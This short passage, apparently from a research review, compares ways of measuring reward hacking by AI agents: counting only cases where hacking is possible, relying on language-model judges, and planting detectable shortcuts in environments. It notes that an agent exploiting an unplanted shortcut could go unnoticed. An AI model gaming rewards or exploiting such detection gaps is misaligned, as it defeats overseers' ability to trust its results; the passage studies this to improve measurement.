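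The rate of hacking also depends on which cases are counted. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (November 2026) counts only examples in which hacking is possible, and defines hacking as behaviour that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. This definition requires an estimate of the true reward, which comes mostly from another language model. BAITBENCH also uses language models as judges, and both belong to model families that it tests.

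*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026) avoids this reliance by building shortcuts into an environment so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent uses them. An agent that finds a shortcut the researchers did not plant could still go unnoticed.
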